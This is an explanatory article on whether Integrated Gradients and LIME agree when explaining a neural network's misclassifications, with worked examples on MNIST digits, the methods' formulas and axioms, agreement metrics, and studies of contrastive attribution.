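# Do Integrated Gradients and LIME agree on why a neural network misclassifies an input?

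## What does it mean to explain a misclassification by its inputs?

Integrated Gradients and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are two widely used methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. Each scores every part of an input, such as a pixel, an image region or a word, by its contribution to that output, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the input. Both methods are post-hoc, meaning they run after training and don't change the network. Engineers often use them when a classifier gets something wrong. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

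In *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and looked at 5s that it took for other digits. For one of them, the Integrated Gradients heatmap marks pixels on the left that round off the upper half of the digit and pixels on the right that close the loop, so that the top of the 5 resembles a 9. LIME scores whole patches of the same image, so its heatmap is coarser. They showed 29 software-engineering researchers both heatmaps, along with a third explanation built from features such as brightness and slant, and asked which, if any, gave a possible reason for the mistake. Integrated Gradients got 23 votes and LIME got 5. The voters clearly preferred Integrated Gradients, but they were judging how the heatmaps looked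 and had no way to check what the network had actually used.

### Scores, classes and errors

A digit classifier produces ten numbers, called logits, one for each digit, and predicts the digit with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, note that one can read these numbers as a probability distribution over the classes, though they treat them only as a surrogate for confidence. The true class is the label that a person has given the image.

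Suppose the network gives the 5 a logit of 4.0 for "9", 3.2 for "5", 1.0 for "3" and −2.0 for each of the other seven digits. Softmax turns these into 66% for "9", 30% for "5", 3% for "3" and about 1% for the rest together. The margin, meaning the wrong class's score minus the true class's score, is 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8 in logits. It is positive and no other class scores higher than "9", so the network misclassifies the image as a 9. Maryam and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and use softmax values, which gives 0.30 − 0.66 = −0.36, where a negative number signals an error.

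An input attribution is a list of scores, one per part of the input, for one such output, called the target. The target could be the logit for "9", the logit for "5" or the margin between them; the examples below use the margin. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reserve the word "attribution" for splitting a single prediction into contributions, and use "explanation" more broadly, to include rules, similar examples and hypothetical changes as well. They also stress that every attribution depends on assumptions, such as what counts as an absent pixel.

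### Three questions behind one "why"

A tester who asks why the network misclassified the 5 as a 9 may want to know which parts of the image support the 9, which change to the image would make the network classify it as a 5, or what went wrong in the training or the data. Attribution directly addresses only the first of these questions.

Erasing the region that most supports a wrong answer may not correct it, even when the attribution is exactly right. Suppose a network is so simple that the margin is a sum over five regions of the digit. The stroke that closes the loop adds 0.60, the rounded left stroke 0.50 and the top bar 0.15, while the lower bowl subtracts 0.40 and the tail 0.05. The total is 0.8, as before. Erasing the closing stroke leaves a margin of 0.2, so the network still answers 9. Erasing only the left stroke leaves 0.3. Erasing both lowers the margin to −0.3, and the network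 answers 5. In a real network the regions interact, so subtracting a region's score may not give the margin that remains after erasing it.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make this point about weights in general. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs whose change alters the decision, where changing only some of them would not. The two strokes above form such a set. In one of their examples, a system refuses a loan, and the largest weights fall on the applicant's income and the size of the loan. The applicant still cannot tell whether changing one of these would be enough, or whether changing both would still fail. Their case studies of business decisions compare counterfactuals with SHAP, a scoring method based on game theory. They did not test Integrated Gradients or single out misclassified inputs.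 But the objection should carry over to both methods here, because the sizes of the weights do not show where the threshold lies.

The cause of an error may be even further removed from what the heatmap shows. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) examined 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They point out that a network with bug-free code can still go wrong because its learning settings are misconfigured or its training set does not represent the cases it will encounter.

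In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether attributions reveal mislabelled training data. They flipped the labels of 10% of the training images for a network that tells birds from dogs. They then compared the heatmap for a mislabelled image with the heatmap for the same image from a network trained on its correct label. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested, including Integrated Gradients and LIME. These were training images with bad labels rather than errors on a test set, but the result suggests that labelling faults are hard to detect from a heatmap. Some other faults are easier to detect. When the researchers planted a misleading background, the methods did put weight on it.

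If a labelling fault caused the misclassification, explaining it requires evidence about the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input, alongside data attribution, which scores training examples. The most direct form of data attribution removes one training example, retrains the network and measures what changes. Doing this for every example takes a great deal of computation, and much of the later work on data attribution is about finding approximations that need less.

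### Errors from the test set and errors made to order

Inputs that a network gets wrong are called failure-inducing inputs, and researchers get them in two ways. Natural errors turn up when the network runs on a test set. A good network makes few of them: the one that Zohdinasab and colleagues trained reached 99.8% accuracy and misread only 11 of the 5s in the MNIST test set. They wanted 250. So they added 35 images from DeepJanus, a program that redraws a digit after shifting the control points of its outline, and 204 from Sinvad, which alters the compressed code from which a generative network draws the digit. (The 5 at the start of this section is a natural error, since the survey used only images from MNIST itself.)

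Unlike most natural errors, a generated error may rest on a wrong label. The generator alters a real 5 and keeps the label 5, even if the image no longer looks like one. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to label such images. Among the altered 5s that people could still recognise as digits, 93% of those from DeepJanus still looked like 5s, compared with 58% of those from Sinvad. Zohdinasab and colleagues cite this study as their reason for choosing the two generators, but its figures for digits support DeepJanus much better than Sinvad, which came fourth of five. If the same rates held for their 250 images, about 88 would no longer look like 5s. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different networks.

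Maryam and colleagues found something similar with newer generators. When allowed to make larger alterations, one of their generators produced 99 misclassified images. Human assessors agreed that 73 of these were digits, and only 36 still showed the original digit. Their search also stops at the first image the network misclassifies, so the images it produces are probably just past the border between two classes, whereas a natural error can have a margin of any size.

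Attributions can explain a misclassification only if the network's answer is wrong. If an image generated as a 5 has turned into a 3, the network is correct to label it a 3, and two heatmaps that both mark the strokes that make it a 3 explain a correct answer.

### Agreement, faithfulness and plausibility

Two attributions agree when they give similar scores for the same network, input and target. An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it looks reasonable to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as persuasiveness regardless of whether the model was right or the interpretation is faithful. The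 23 votes for Integrated Gradients measured plausibility.

The distinction matters more for errors than for correct answers. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that wrong predictions should be as interpretable as correct ones, and that a method can score well on tests that rely on human labels by showing what the network *should* have used. A heatmap that highlights an empty corner looks like a bad explanation, but it may accurately show what a flawed network used.

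They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it would get better at spotting the classifier's errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

Integrated Gradients and LIME can agree on an explanation that is not faithful to the network. Suppose a writer left off the tail at the lower left of a 5, and the network's margin for "9" is 0.2 + 0.6 × (brightness of the loop) − 2 × (brightness of the lower-left corner). The loop is white (1) and the corner is black (0), so the margin is 0.8 and the network classifies the image as a 9. Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline, here an all-black image, and LIME measures how the output changes when it switches regions off, here by painting them black. Because the corner is already black, both methods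 give it a score of 0, and both give the loop 0.6 (leaving aside any shrinkage in LIME's fit). This explanation is plausible, since a closed loop looks like a 9. But erasing the loop leaves a margin of 0.2, so the network would still classify the image as a 9, while drawing even a half-bright tail in the corner would lower the margin to −0.2 and correct the error. Both heatmaps leave out the corner, although the output depends on it most.

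### Measuring agreement

The raw scores of two attribution methods are hard to compare, according to 24 of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed. For instance, LIME's scores are the coefficients of a fitted linear model, while SHAP's add up to a probability. The interviewees instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into formulas, three of which are often used to compare attribution methods.

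The table compares the attribution from the five-region example (method A) with an invented alternative (method B). To build such a table from real heatmaps, one would first have to sum the Integrated Gradients pixel scores within each LIME region.

| Region of the 5 | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke closing the loop | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| Rounded left stroke | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Lower bowl | −0.40 | +0.25 |
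| Top bar | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Tail | −0.05 | −0.05 |

*Top-k overlap*, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two attributions share, with features ranked by absolute score. For k = 3, suppose method A picks the closing stroke, the left stroke and the bowl, and method B picks the left stroke, the bowl and the top bar. They share two of three, so the overlap is 0.67. This is only slightly above chance, since two random picks of three regions from five would overlap by 0.6 on average.

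*Sign agreement* counts a shared top feature only if both methods give it the same sign. The left stroke is counted, but the bowl is not, because method A treats it as evidence against the 9 and method B treats it as evidence for the 9. Sign agreement is therefore 1/3.

*Spearman rank correlation* compares the order of all the features. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and without ties it equals 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Ranked by absolute value, the regions are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in method A and 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 in method B. The squared differences are 9, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so D = 12 and the correlation is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. Ranking by signed value instead, from most positive to most negative, moves the bowl to last place in method A but leaves it second in method B. D rises to 20 and the correlation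 falls to 0. The same two heatmaps can therefore appear moderately similar or unrelated depending on whether the ranking uses absolute or signed values, which a study may mention only in its appendix.

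## How do Integrated Gradients and LIME compute their explanations?

Integrated Gradients moves the input from a baseline to its actual values in small steps, and at each step it computes how strongly the output responds to each pixel. LIME instead switches off random parts of the input, records the output each time and fits a linear model to the results.

### Why a single gradient is not enough

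The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. In a linear model, the gradients are the coefficients, and multiplying a coefficient by its feature's value gives that feature's exact contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) start from this idea in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and give a small example where it fails.

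Their network has one input and computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common building block that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, and x is the only feature that could be responsible. But the output has saturated, meaning the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and x gets no credit.

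Softmax probabilities saturate too. The derivative of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the network gives the class 50% and 0.01 when it gives 99%. Gradients of the probability therefore tend to be smallest for the network's most confident errors. In a two-class network, this effect shrinks every pixel's gradient by the same factor, so the scores get smaller but their ranking stays the same. Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem because it can reduce one pixel's gradient to zero while leaving its neighbour's unchanged.

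Gradients are also noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) fed an image classifier consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output, so a heatmap drawn from a single gradient is noisy too.

### The path integral

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over many inputs, which lie on the straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline these are dimmed copies of the image: 30% of the way along, every pixel has 30% of its final brightness. The score of pixel i is

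IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ the baseline, F the target and α the position along the line. The integral is the average gradient for pixel i, and the factor in front of it is the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. A pixel that equals its baseline value therefore scores 0, which is why the black corner in the earlier example scored 0.

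In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. The input changes by 2, so Integrated Gradients attributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to x, which is the whole change in the output.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Each term in the sum takes one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, whose output was highly nonlinear.

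### The axioms

The case for Integrated Gradients rests on properties that one can prove, which Sundararajan and colleagues call axioms. Three of them matter most here.

*Sensitivity* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this, as the saturated example shows.

A method satisfies *implementation invariance* if it gives the same attributions to any two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if their layers differ. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function the network computes. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass the output's score backwards through the network one layer at a time. They avoid saturation by comparing each unit with a reference value, but this replaces gradients with finite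 differences. The chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences in general, so these methods can give different attributions to networks that compute the same function.

*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). Integrated Gradients has this property because each small step along the line changes F by the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times its own small movement. Over all the steps, the changes in F add up to F(x) − F(x′), and each pixel's products add up to its score. Completeness also guarantees sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, it must receive the whole change in F. A user can also check the calculation by comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′), and add steps if they don't match.

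Completeness means that the scores for a misclassified input add up to its margin minus the baseline's margin, so they add up to the input's margin only if the baseline's is 0. Suppose a network favours "9" over "5" by a margin of 0.8 for an image of a 5, and by −0.3 for an all-black baseline. The scores then add up to 1.1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, so that one can read the attributions as dividing up the output itself. But they had the probability of one class in mind, and a black image for which that probability is near zero could still have a sizeable margin between two particular classes.

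Sundararajan and colleagues considered testing attributions by altering the highlighted pixels and checking whether the score fell. They relied on proofs instead because they concluded that no such test could tell whether a strange result came from a bad attribution method, a network behaving badly, or an altered image unlike anything in the training data. The problem is worse for errors, because a network that misclassifies an image is behaving badly.

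The axioms rule out some methods but still allow more than one. Any path from the baseline to the input gives complete attributions with the same total, but how that total is divided among the pixels depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line, saying that only it treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It offers four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of attribution methods. One set combines completeness with three other conditions, including that a feature the network ignores must score 0. These results give anyone who accepts the axioms and the baseline a good reason to prefer Integrated Gradients,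 but none of the axioms requires that removing the top-ranked pixels would correct an error.

### From pixels to words

A sentence can't be dimmed gradually like an image, because there is nothing halfway between a word and no word. But text networks turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline's numbers to the input's. Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros as the baseline for each token. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents no importance.

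The formula then gives one score for each number in each embedding. Nobody could interpret these scores directly, so researchers usually add them up within each token. Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the average gradients along the path are 0.3 and 0.5. The two scores are 0.6 and −0.5, so the token's score is 0.1. Summing preserves completeness because regrouping the scores doesn't change their total, but a token with a score near zero may contain large contributions that cancel out.

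Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. In "how many" questions, the scores marked those two words as evidence for a numeric answer, as one would hope. They also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. This association could easily cause errors on other questions, although their printed example containing "charles" was a yes/no question.

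### LIME

LIME does not use gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to work with any classifier, so it only has to run the model on new inputs and record the outputs. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the standard image version, which differs from the original paper in several details.

LIME first divides the input into parts. For an image, the parts are superpixels, which the software finds by default with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. For text, the parts are distinct words, so a word that occurs twice gets a single score, while Integrated Gradients scores each occurrence separately.

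LIME then draws random masks, which are lists of ones and zeros, one per part, where 1 leaves the part on and 0 switches it off. The image software gives each superpixel an independent 50% chance of staying on, whereas the method in the original paper first draws a random number of parts to keep. To switch a superpixel off, Ribeiro and colleagues greyed it out. The software fills it with the superpixel's average colour unless the user picks a fixed colour such as black.

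LIME runs the network on each altered image, 1,000 times by default, and records the target's value. It gives each result a weight that depends on how much of the original image is left. If s is the share of superpixels still on, the default weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √s)² / (2 × 0.25²))

The weight is 0.98 when a tenth of the superpixels are off, 0.50 when half are off and 0.02 when nine tenths are off. Images close to the original therefore count for more, which is meant to make the explanation local. But fair coin flips rarely produce such images. Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 superpixels in an average photograph. With that many, nearly every mask leaves between 22 and 38 superpixels on, and the weights for those masks range only from about 0.29 to 0.72. LIME's evidence about a misclassified photograph therefore comes mostly from versions of it with about half the superpixels off.

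The last step is to fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the masks. If yⱼ is the output for mask j, πⱼ its weight, and zⱼᵢ is 1 when mask j leaves superpixel i on, LIME picks the coefficients w that minimise

Σⱼ πⱼ (yⱼ − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzⱼᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

The first part measures how badly the linear model fits, and the second, a ridge penalty, pulls the coefficients towards 0. The coefficient wᵢ is the score of superpixel i, and LIME usually displays the five superpixels with the largest positive scores. In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues instead first chose a small number of features with a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly 0, then fitted the linear model to those features without a penalty. Because the masks are random, two runs on the same image can give different scores.

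Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. It assigned probabilities of 32% to "electric guitar", 24% to "acoustic guitar" and 21% to "Labrador". LIME highlighted the fretboard as the explanation for "electric guitar". The researchers found this reassuring because it suggested that the network's mistake was understandable, but this is a judgement of plausibility based on one image.

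LIME can't express some causes of error. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular superpixels can't explain the label.

Sources disagree on whether LIME handles saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee sensitivity, because all of its samples might lie on the flat part of the function. Sarpong and Commey, in their comparison of methods, list LIME as satisfying it. The answer seems to depend on what LIME substitutes for the features it turns off. If it uses the baseline value, it compares the outputs at the input and the baseline directly. In the saturated example, the output is 1 with x on and 0 with x off, so x would get the full score of 1 (before any penalty). But if LIME fills each superpixel with its average colour, an evenly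 white superpixel looks the same on and off, so it scores 0 even if turning it black would change the network's output. Garreau and Mardaoui point out the same risk for any superpixel that closely resembles its replacement, and it could matter for white digits on a black background.

### Four related methods

Studies that compare Integrated Gradients with LIME often include other methods too. SHAP scores a feature by how much adding it changes the output, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. A common version, KernelSHAP, uses LIME's linear fit with different weights and no penalty. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Grad-CAM weights each internal map in a late layer of an image network by the average gradient of the class score on that map, then adds the maps and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap. RISE covers the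 image with random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible, so it needs no gradients or linear fit.

### A worked example in which the top feature differs

Take a network with only two classes and an image with only two regions, whose brightnesses are x₁ and x₂. The margin is

f = x₁x₂² + 0.2x₁ − 0.1

Both regions are white, so the input is (1, 1), the margin is 1.1 and the network misclassifies the image. Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline, (0, 0), where the margin is −0.1. LIME treats each region as one superpixel and removes it by painting it black. Both methods therefore score the same two regions and use black to represent a missing one.

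Integrated Gradients follows the line from black to white, along which both regions have the same brightness α. The gradient for the first region is x₂² + 0.2, which is α² + 0.2 on this line, and its average from α = 0 to α = 1 is 1/3 + 0.2 = 0.533. The gradient for the second region is 2x₁x₂, or 2α², with an average of 0.667. Each region's brightness changes by 1, so the scores equal these averages, (0.533, 0.667). They add up to 1.2, the difference between 1.1 and −0.1, as completeness requires.

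With two regions there are four masks, so LIME can try them all. Suppose it weights them equally and uses no penalty. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, with equal weights and many random masks that each keep a region with probability 1/2, a region's coefficient is the average output with the region on minus the average output with it off. With the first region on, the margins are 1.1 and 0.1, and with it off they are both −0.1. The averages are 0.6 and −0.1, so the first region's coefficient is 0.7. For the second region the averages are 0.5 and 0, so its coefficient is 0.5. The linear model is −0.35 + 0.7z₁ + 0.5z₂.

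| Regions left on | Actual margin | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| First only | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Second only | −0.1 | 0.15 |
| Neither | −0.1 | −0.35 |

Integrated Gradients therefore ranks the second region first, and LIME ranks the first region first. Both calculations are correct, but Integrated Gradients uses gradients along the diagonal of a square, where the two regions brighten together, while LIME uses outputs at the square's four corners. The rankings differ because of the term x₂². At the corners x₂ is either 0 or 1, so squaring it has no effect, and LIME would give the same scores if the network computed x₁x₂ instead of x₁x₂². Removing the square would change the Integrated Gradients scores to (0.7, 0.5), the same as LIME's.

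The checks that come with each method don't resolve the disagreement. The Integrated Gradients scores satisfy completeness exactly. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits its own samples and reporting the fit to the user. Here the linear model is off by 0.25 at every corner and accounts for about 75% of the variation in the margin. A user could tell from this that the regions interact, but not which region should rank first.

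LIME's scores also add up to 1.2 in this case, but only because there are two regions and the weights are equal. Under the default formula, the image with both regions on has a weight of 1, each image with one region on has a weight of 0.50, and the black image has a weight of 0.0003. The black image then has almost no effect on the fit, and without a penalty the scores are about (1.2, 1.0). The ranking is the same, but the scores now add up to 2.2, well above the actual change in the margin.

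For someone trying to correct the error, the better region to darken depends on how much it is darkened. Blacking out the first region lowers the margin to −0.1, so the network classifies the image correctly, whereas blacking out the second leaves a margin of 0.1 and the image is still misclassified. With milder changes, darkening the second region lowers the margin more. Dimming it by 10% lowers the margin by 0.19, compared with 0.12 for the first region, and the second region continues to have the larger effect until the dimmed region is down to 20% of its brightness.

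## Should the explanation be about the wrong class or the right one?

When a classifier is right, the predicted class is also the true class, so one heatmap covers both. When it misclassifies a 5 as a 9, the person explaining the error has to choose which output to attribute. Attributing the logit for "9" shows which parts of the image supported the wrong answer. Attributing the logit for "5" shows which parts counted for or against the right answer, which helps a tester who suspects that the network failed to detect a stroke. Attributing the margin, which is the "9" logit minus the "5" logit, shows which parts put the 9 ahead.

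The choice can change which region ranks first. Suppose region A of an image adds 2.0 to the wrong class's logit and 1.8 to the true class's, perhaps because it is a stroke that 9s and 5s share. Region B adds 0.9 to the wrong class's logit and subtracts 0.3 from the true class's.

| Target | Region A | Region B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class's logit | +2.0 | +0.9 | A |
| True class's logit | +1.8 | −0.3 | A |
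| Margin | +0.2 | +1.2 | B |

Region A has the highest score for the wrong class, but it helps the true class almost as much, so it adds only 0.2 to the wrong class's lead. Region B adds 1.2. Suppose the true class is 0.3 ahead when both regions are black. The wrong class then leads by 0.2 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 1.1 on the full image. Blacking out A lowers that lead to 0.9 and the error remains, while blacking out B lowers it to −0.1 and corrects the error. A tester who had only the wrong class's heatmap would have blacked out A first.

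Each logit here is a sum of the regions' contributions, so Integrated Gradients and LIME give the same scores, recovering those contributions exactly, if both use black for a missing region and LIME applies no penalty. But if one person runs Integrated Gradients on the wrong class's logit and another runs LIME on the margin, their rankings will be opposite and the methods will seem to disagree.

### Getting the margin by subtraction

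Neither method needs a special version for the margin. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and Integrated Gradients only averages gradients and multiplies them by a fixed change in the input. With the same baseline and steps, therefore,

IGᵢ(z_w − z_t) = IGᵢ(z_w) − IGᵢ(z_t)

where z_w and z_t are the logits of the wrong class and the true class.

For LIME, put the masks in a matrix Z, their weights in a diagonal matrix Π and the recorded outputs in a list y. Once the columns of Z and the outputs are centred to take care of the constant term, the fitted coefficients are

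w = (ZᵀΠZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀΠy

Everything in front of y depends only on the masks, the weights and the penalty λ, so replacing y with the difference between two lists of outputs gives the difference between their coefficients.

This fails if the two runs draw different random masks, because the sampling noise doesn't cancel. It also fails in versions of LIME that first pick a few features, since they may pick different features for the wrong class and the true class. The subtraction has to come before any step that drops negative scores or rescales each heatmap to its own maximum.

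### Logits or probabilities

Probabilities already compare the classes with one another. In a two-class network, softmax gives the wrong class a probability of

p = e^(z_w) / (e^(z_w) + e^(z_t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_w − z_t)))

so p depends on the margin and nothing else. A single gradient therefore ranks pixels the same way for both. But Integrated Gradients averages p(1 − p) times the margin's gradient along its path, so the steps where the network is close to undecided count most. Its scores for the probability may therefore differ from its scores for the margin by more than a constant factor.

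With more than two classes, the gradient of a class's probability is a weighted sum of the gradients of its margins over the other classes, with more weight on margins over more probable classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM heatmaps before negative values are discarded. For the earlier image of a 5, with probabilities of 30% for "5" and 3% for "3", the margin over "5" gets 87% of the weight and the margin over "3" gets 10%. Near that image, an explanation of the probability of "9" is therefore mostly an explanation of why the network chose 9 over 5.

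A single logit does not compare one class with another. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies with the input, it changes each logit's gradient. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities for every image and produce very different logit heatmaps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering an image classifier so that one corner of a late layer raises all the logits together. Grad-CAM heatmaps for the logit became badly distorted, while those for the probability stayed the same. The experiment did not involve LIME, but the argument applies to any method that explains a single logit.

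Lerma and Lucas conclude that Integrated Gradients should explain probabilities, and that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because it suffers more from saturation. By contrast, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) recommends logits for methods that integrate gradients and probabilities for the Grad-CAM family, based on how well the heatmaps located a planted trigger. It also found that the gap between the two targets shrinks as the number of classes grows. Locating a trigger is a different goal from matching what the probabilities depend on, so both recommendations could be right for their own purposes.

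For a known error, the logit margin avoids much of this dispute. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. The margin equals log(p_w / p_t), so networks with the same probabilities have the same margin. Unlike a probability, the margin doesn't flatten out as the network becomes more confident.

Common software packages differ in which output they explain. LIME's standard package takes a function that returns class probabilities. Captum, a widely used library that includes Integrated Gradients, explains whatever the supplied model returns, which for PyTorch image classifiers is usually logits. Papers differ too. Sundararajan and colleagues had probabilities in mind when they proposed Integrated Gradients, whereas Sarpong and Commey define the function to explain as a logit.

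This mismatch alone can reverse a ranking. If the two-region example is a two-class network, Integrated Gradients on the wrong class's logit scores the regions 2.0 and 0.9. LIME on the wrong class's probability, with all four masks weighted equally and no penalty, scores them 0.04 and 0.28.

### Experiments with contrastive attribution

An attribution is contrastive when it explains one class relative to another, which is often called the foil. Early work such as *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) computed gradients to answer "Why P, rather than Q?" and displayed them with Grad-CAM. For text classifiers, *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) kept only the part of the network's internal representation that is relevant to choosing between two classes.

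Two later methods use the network's typical confusions. *CASE* (2025) looks up which classes the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and removes from the target's gradient whatever it shares with that average. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes the logit margin to automatically extracted concepts instead of pixels, and can average the scores over a set of confused samples. That average would describe a recurring confusion, which a heatmap for one image can't do.

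The cleanest way to test whether the target matters is to change only the target and keep the attribution method fixed. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) does this by repeating experiments from Wang and Wang (2022). Each pixel of ImageNet photographs was nudged by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by its gradient. Across nine networks, following the gradient of the target class's logit raised that logit, but it took a contrastive gradient to raise the class's probability and the network's accuracy. Contrasting the target with its strongest rival gave similar results to contrasting it with a weighted mix of all its rivals.

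Eriksson and colleagues then tested a bird classifier on images where the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. Between the top two classes, this runner-up averaged 29% of their combined probability. When they blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for the runner-up's logit, its average share rose to 46%. With the contrastive version, it rose to 76%. The logit heatmaps for the two classes looked much alike, while the contrastive ones were almost complementary. They did not select misclassified images or test Integrated Gradients or LIME. Still, when the runner-up is the true class, a tester would want to find the regions that favour it over the predicted class.

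In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort the questions that a heatmap might answer along two axes. One separates pointwise questions ("Why husky?") from contrastive ones ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The other separates single classes from groups such as "dog". They argue that existing tests mostly check pointwise explanations of single classes, and they propose four new scores:

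- The Contrastive Contrastivity Score compares two classes, A and B. It blacks out the pixels that most favour B over A, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and summarises A's probability minus B's over all the steps.
- Class Group Contrastivity compares a class with the rest of its group. It averages the fall in that class's probability and the mean rise in the others'.
- The Pointwise Group Score is the mean fall in probability across a group after the evidence for the whole group is gone.
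- The Contrastive Group Score averages the fall in one group's probabilities and the rise in another's.

Elisha and colleagues tested five methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and five on two vision transformers, using three image datasets. They ran Integrated Gradients only on the convolutional networks, where it came last on all four scores. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, its Contrastive Contrastivity Score was 13.5, compared with 15.9 for SHAP, 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 25.1 for the best method, Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers. They blame the low scores on its diffuse heatmaps, which mark many regions that don't separate the classes.

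This ranking warrants some caution. Three of the four researchers helped design the winning method. They also write that Integrated Gradients underperforms on every metric, but in their own results it beats SHAP on the standard deletion test and on three older contrastive scores. The new scores use probabilities, but the researchers' worked example of a contrastive heatmap uses logits, so the target for the other methods is somewhat uncertain.

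The study's main limitation for misclassified inputs is that A was always the network's top prediction and B was the next most likely class in the same group. Explaining an error would require A to be the true class and B the wrong prediction, so that blacking out the highlighted pixels could correct the answer. On two of the datasets, the researchers used a network's top prediction as the true label. They did not report errors separately or test LIME.

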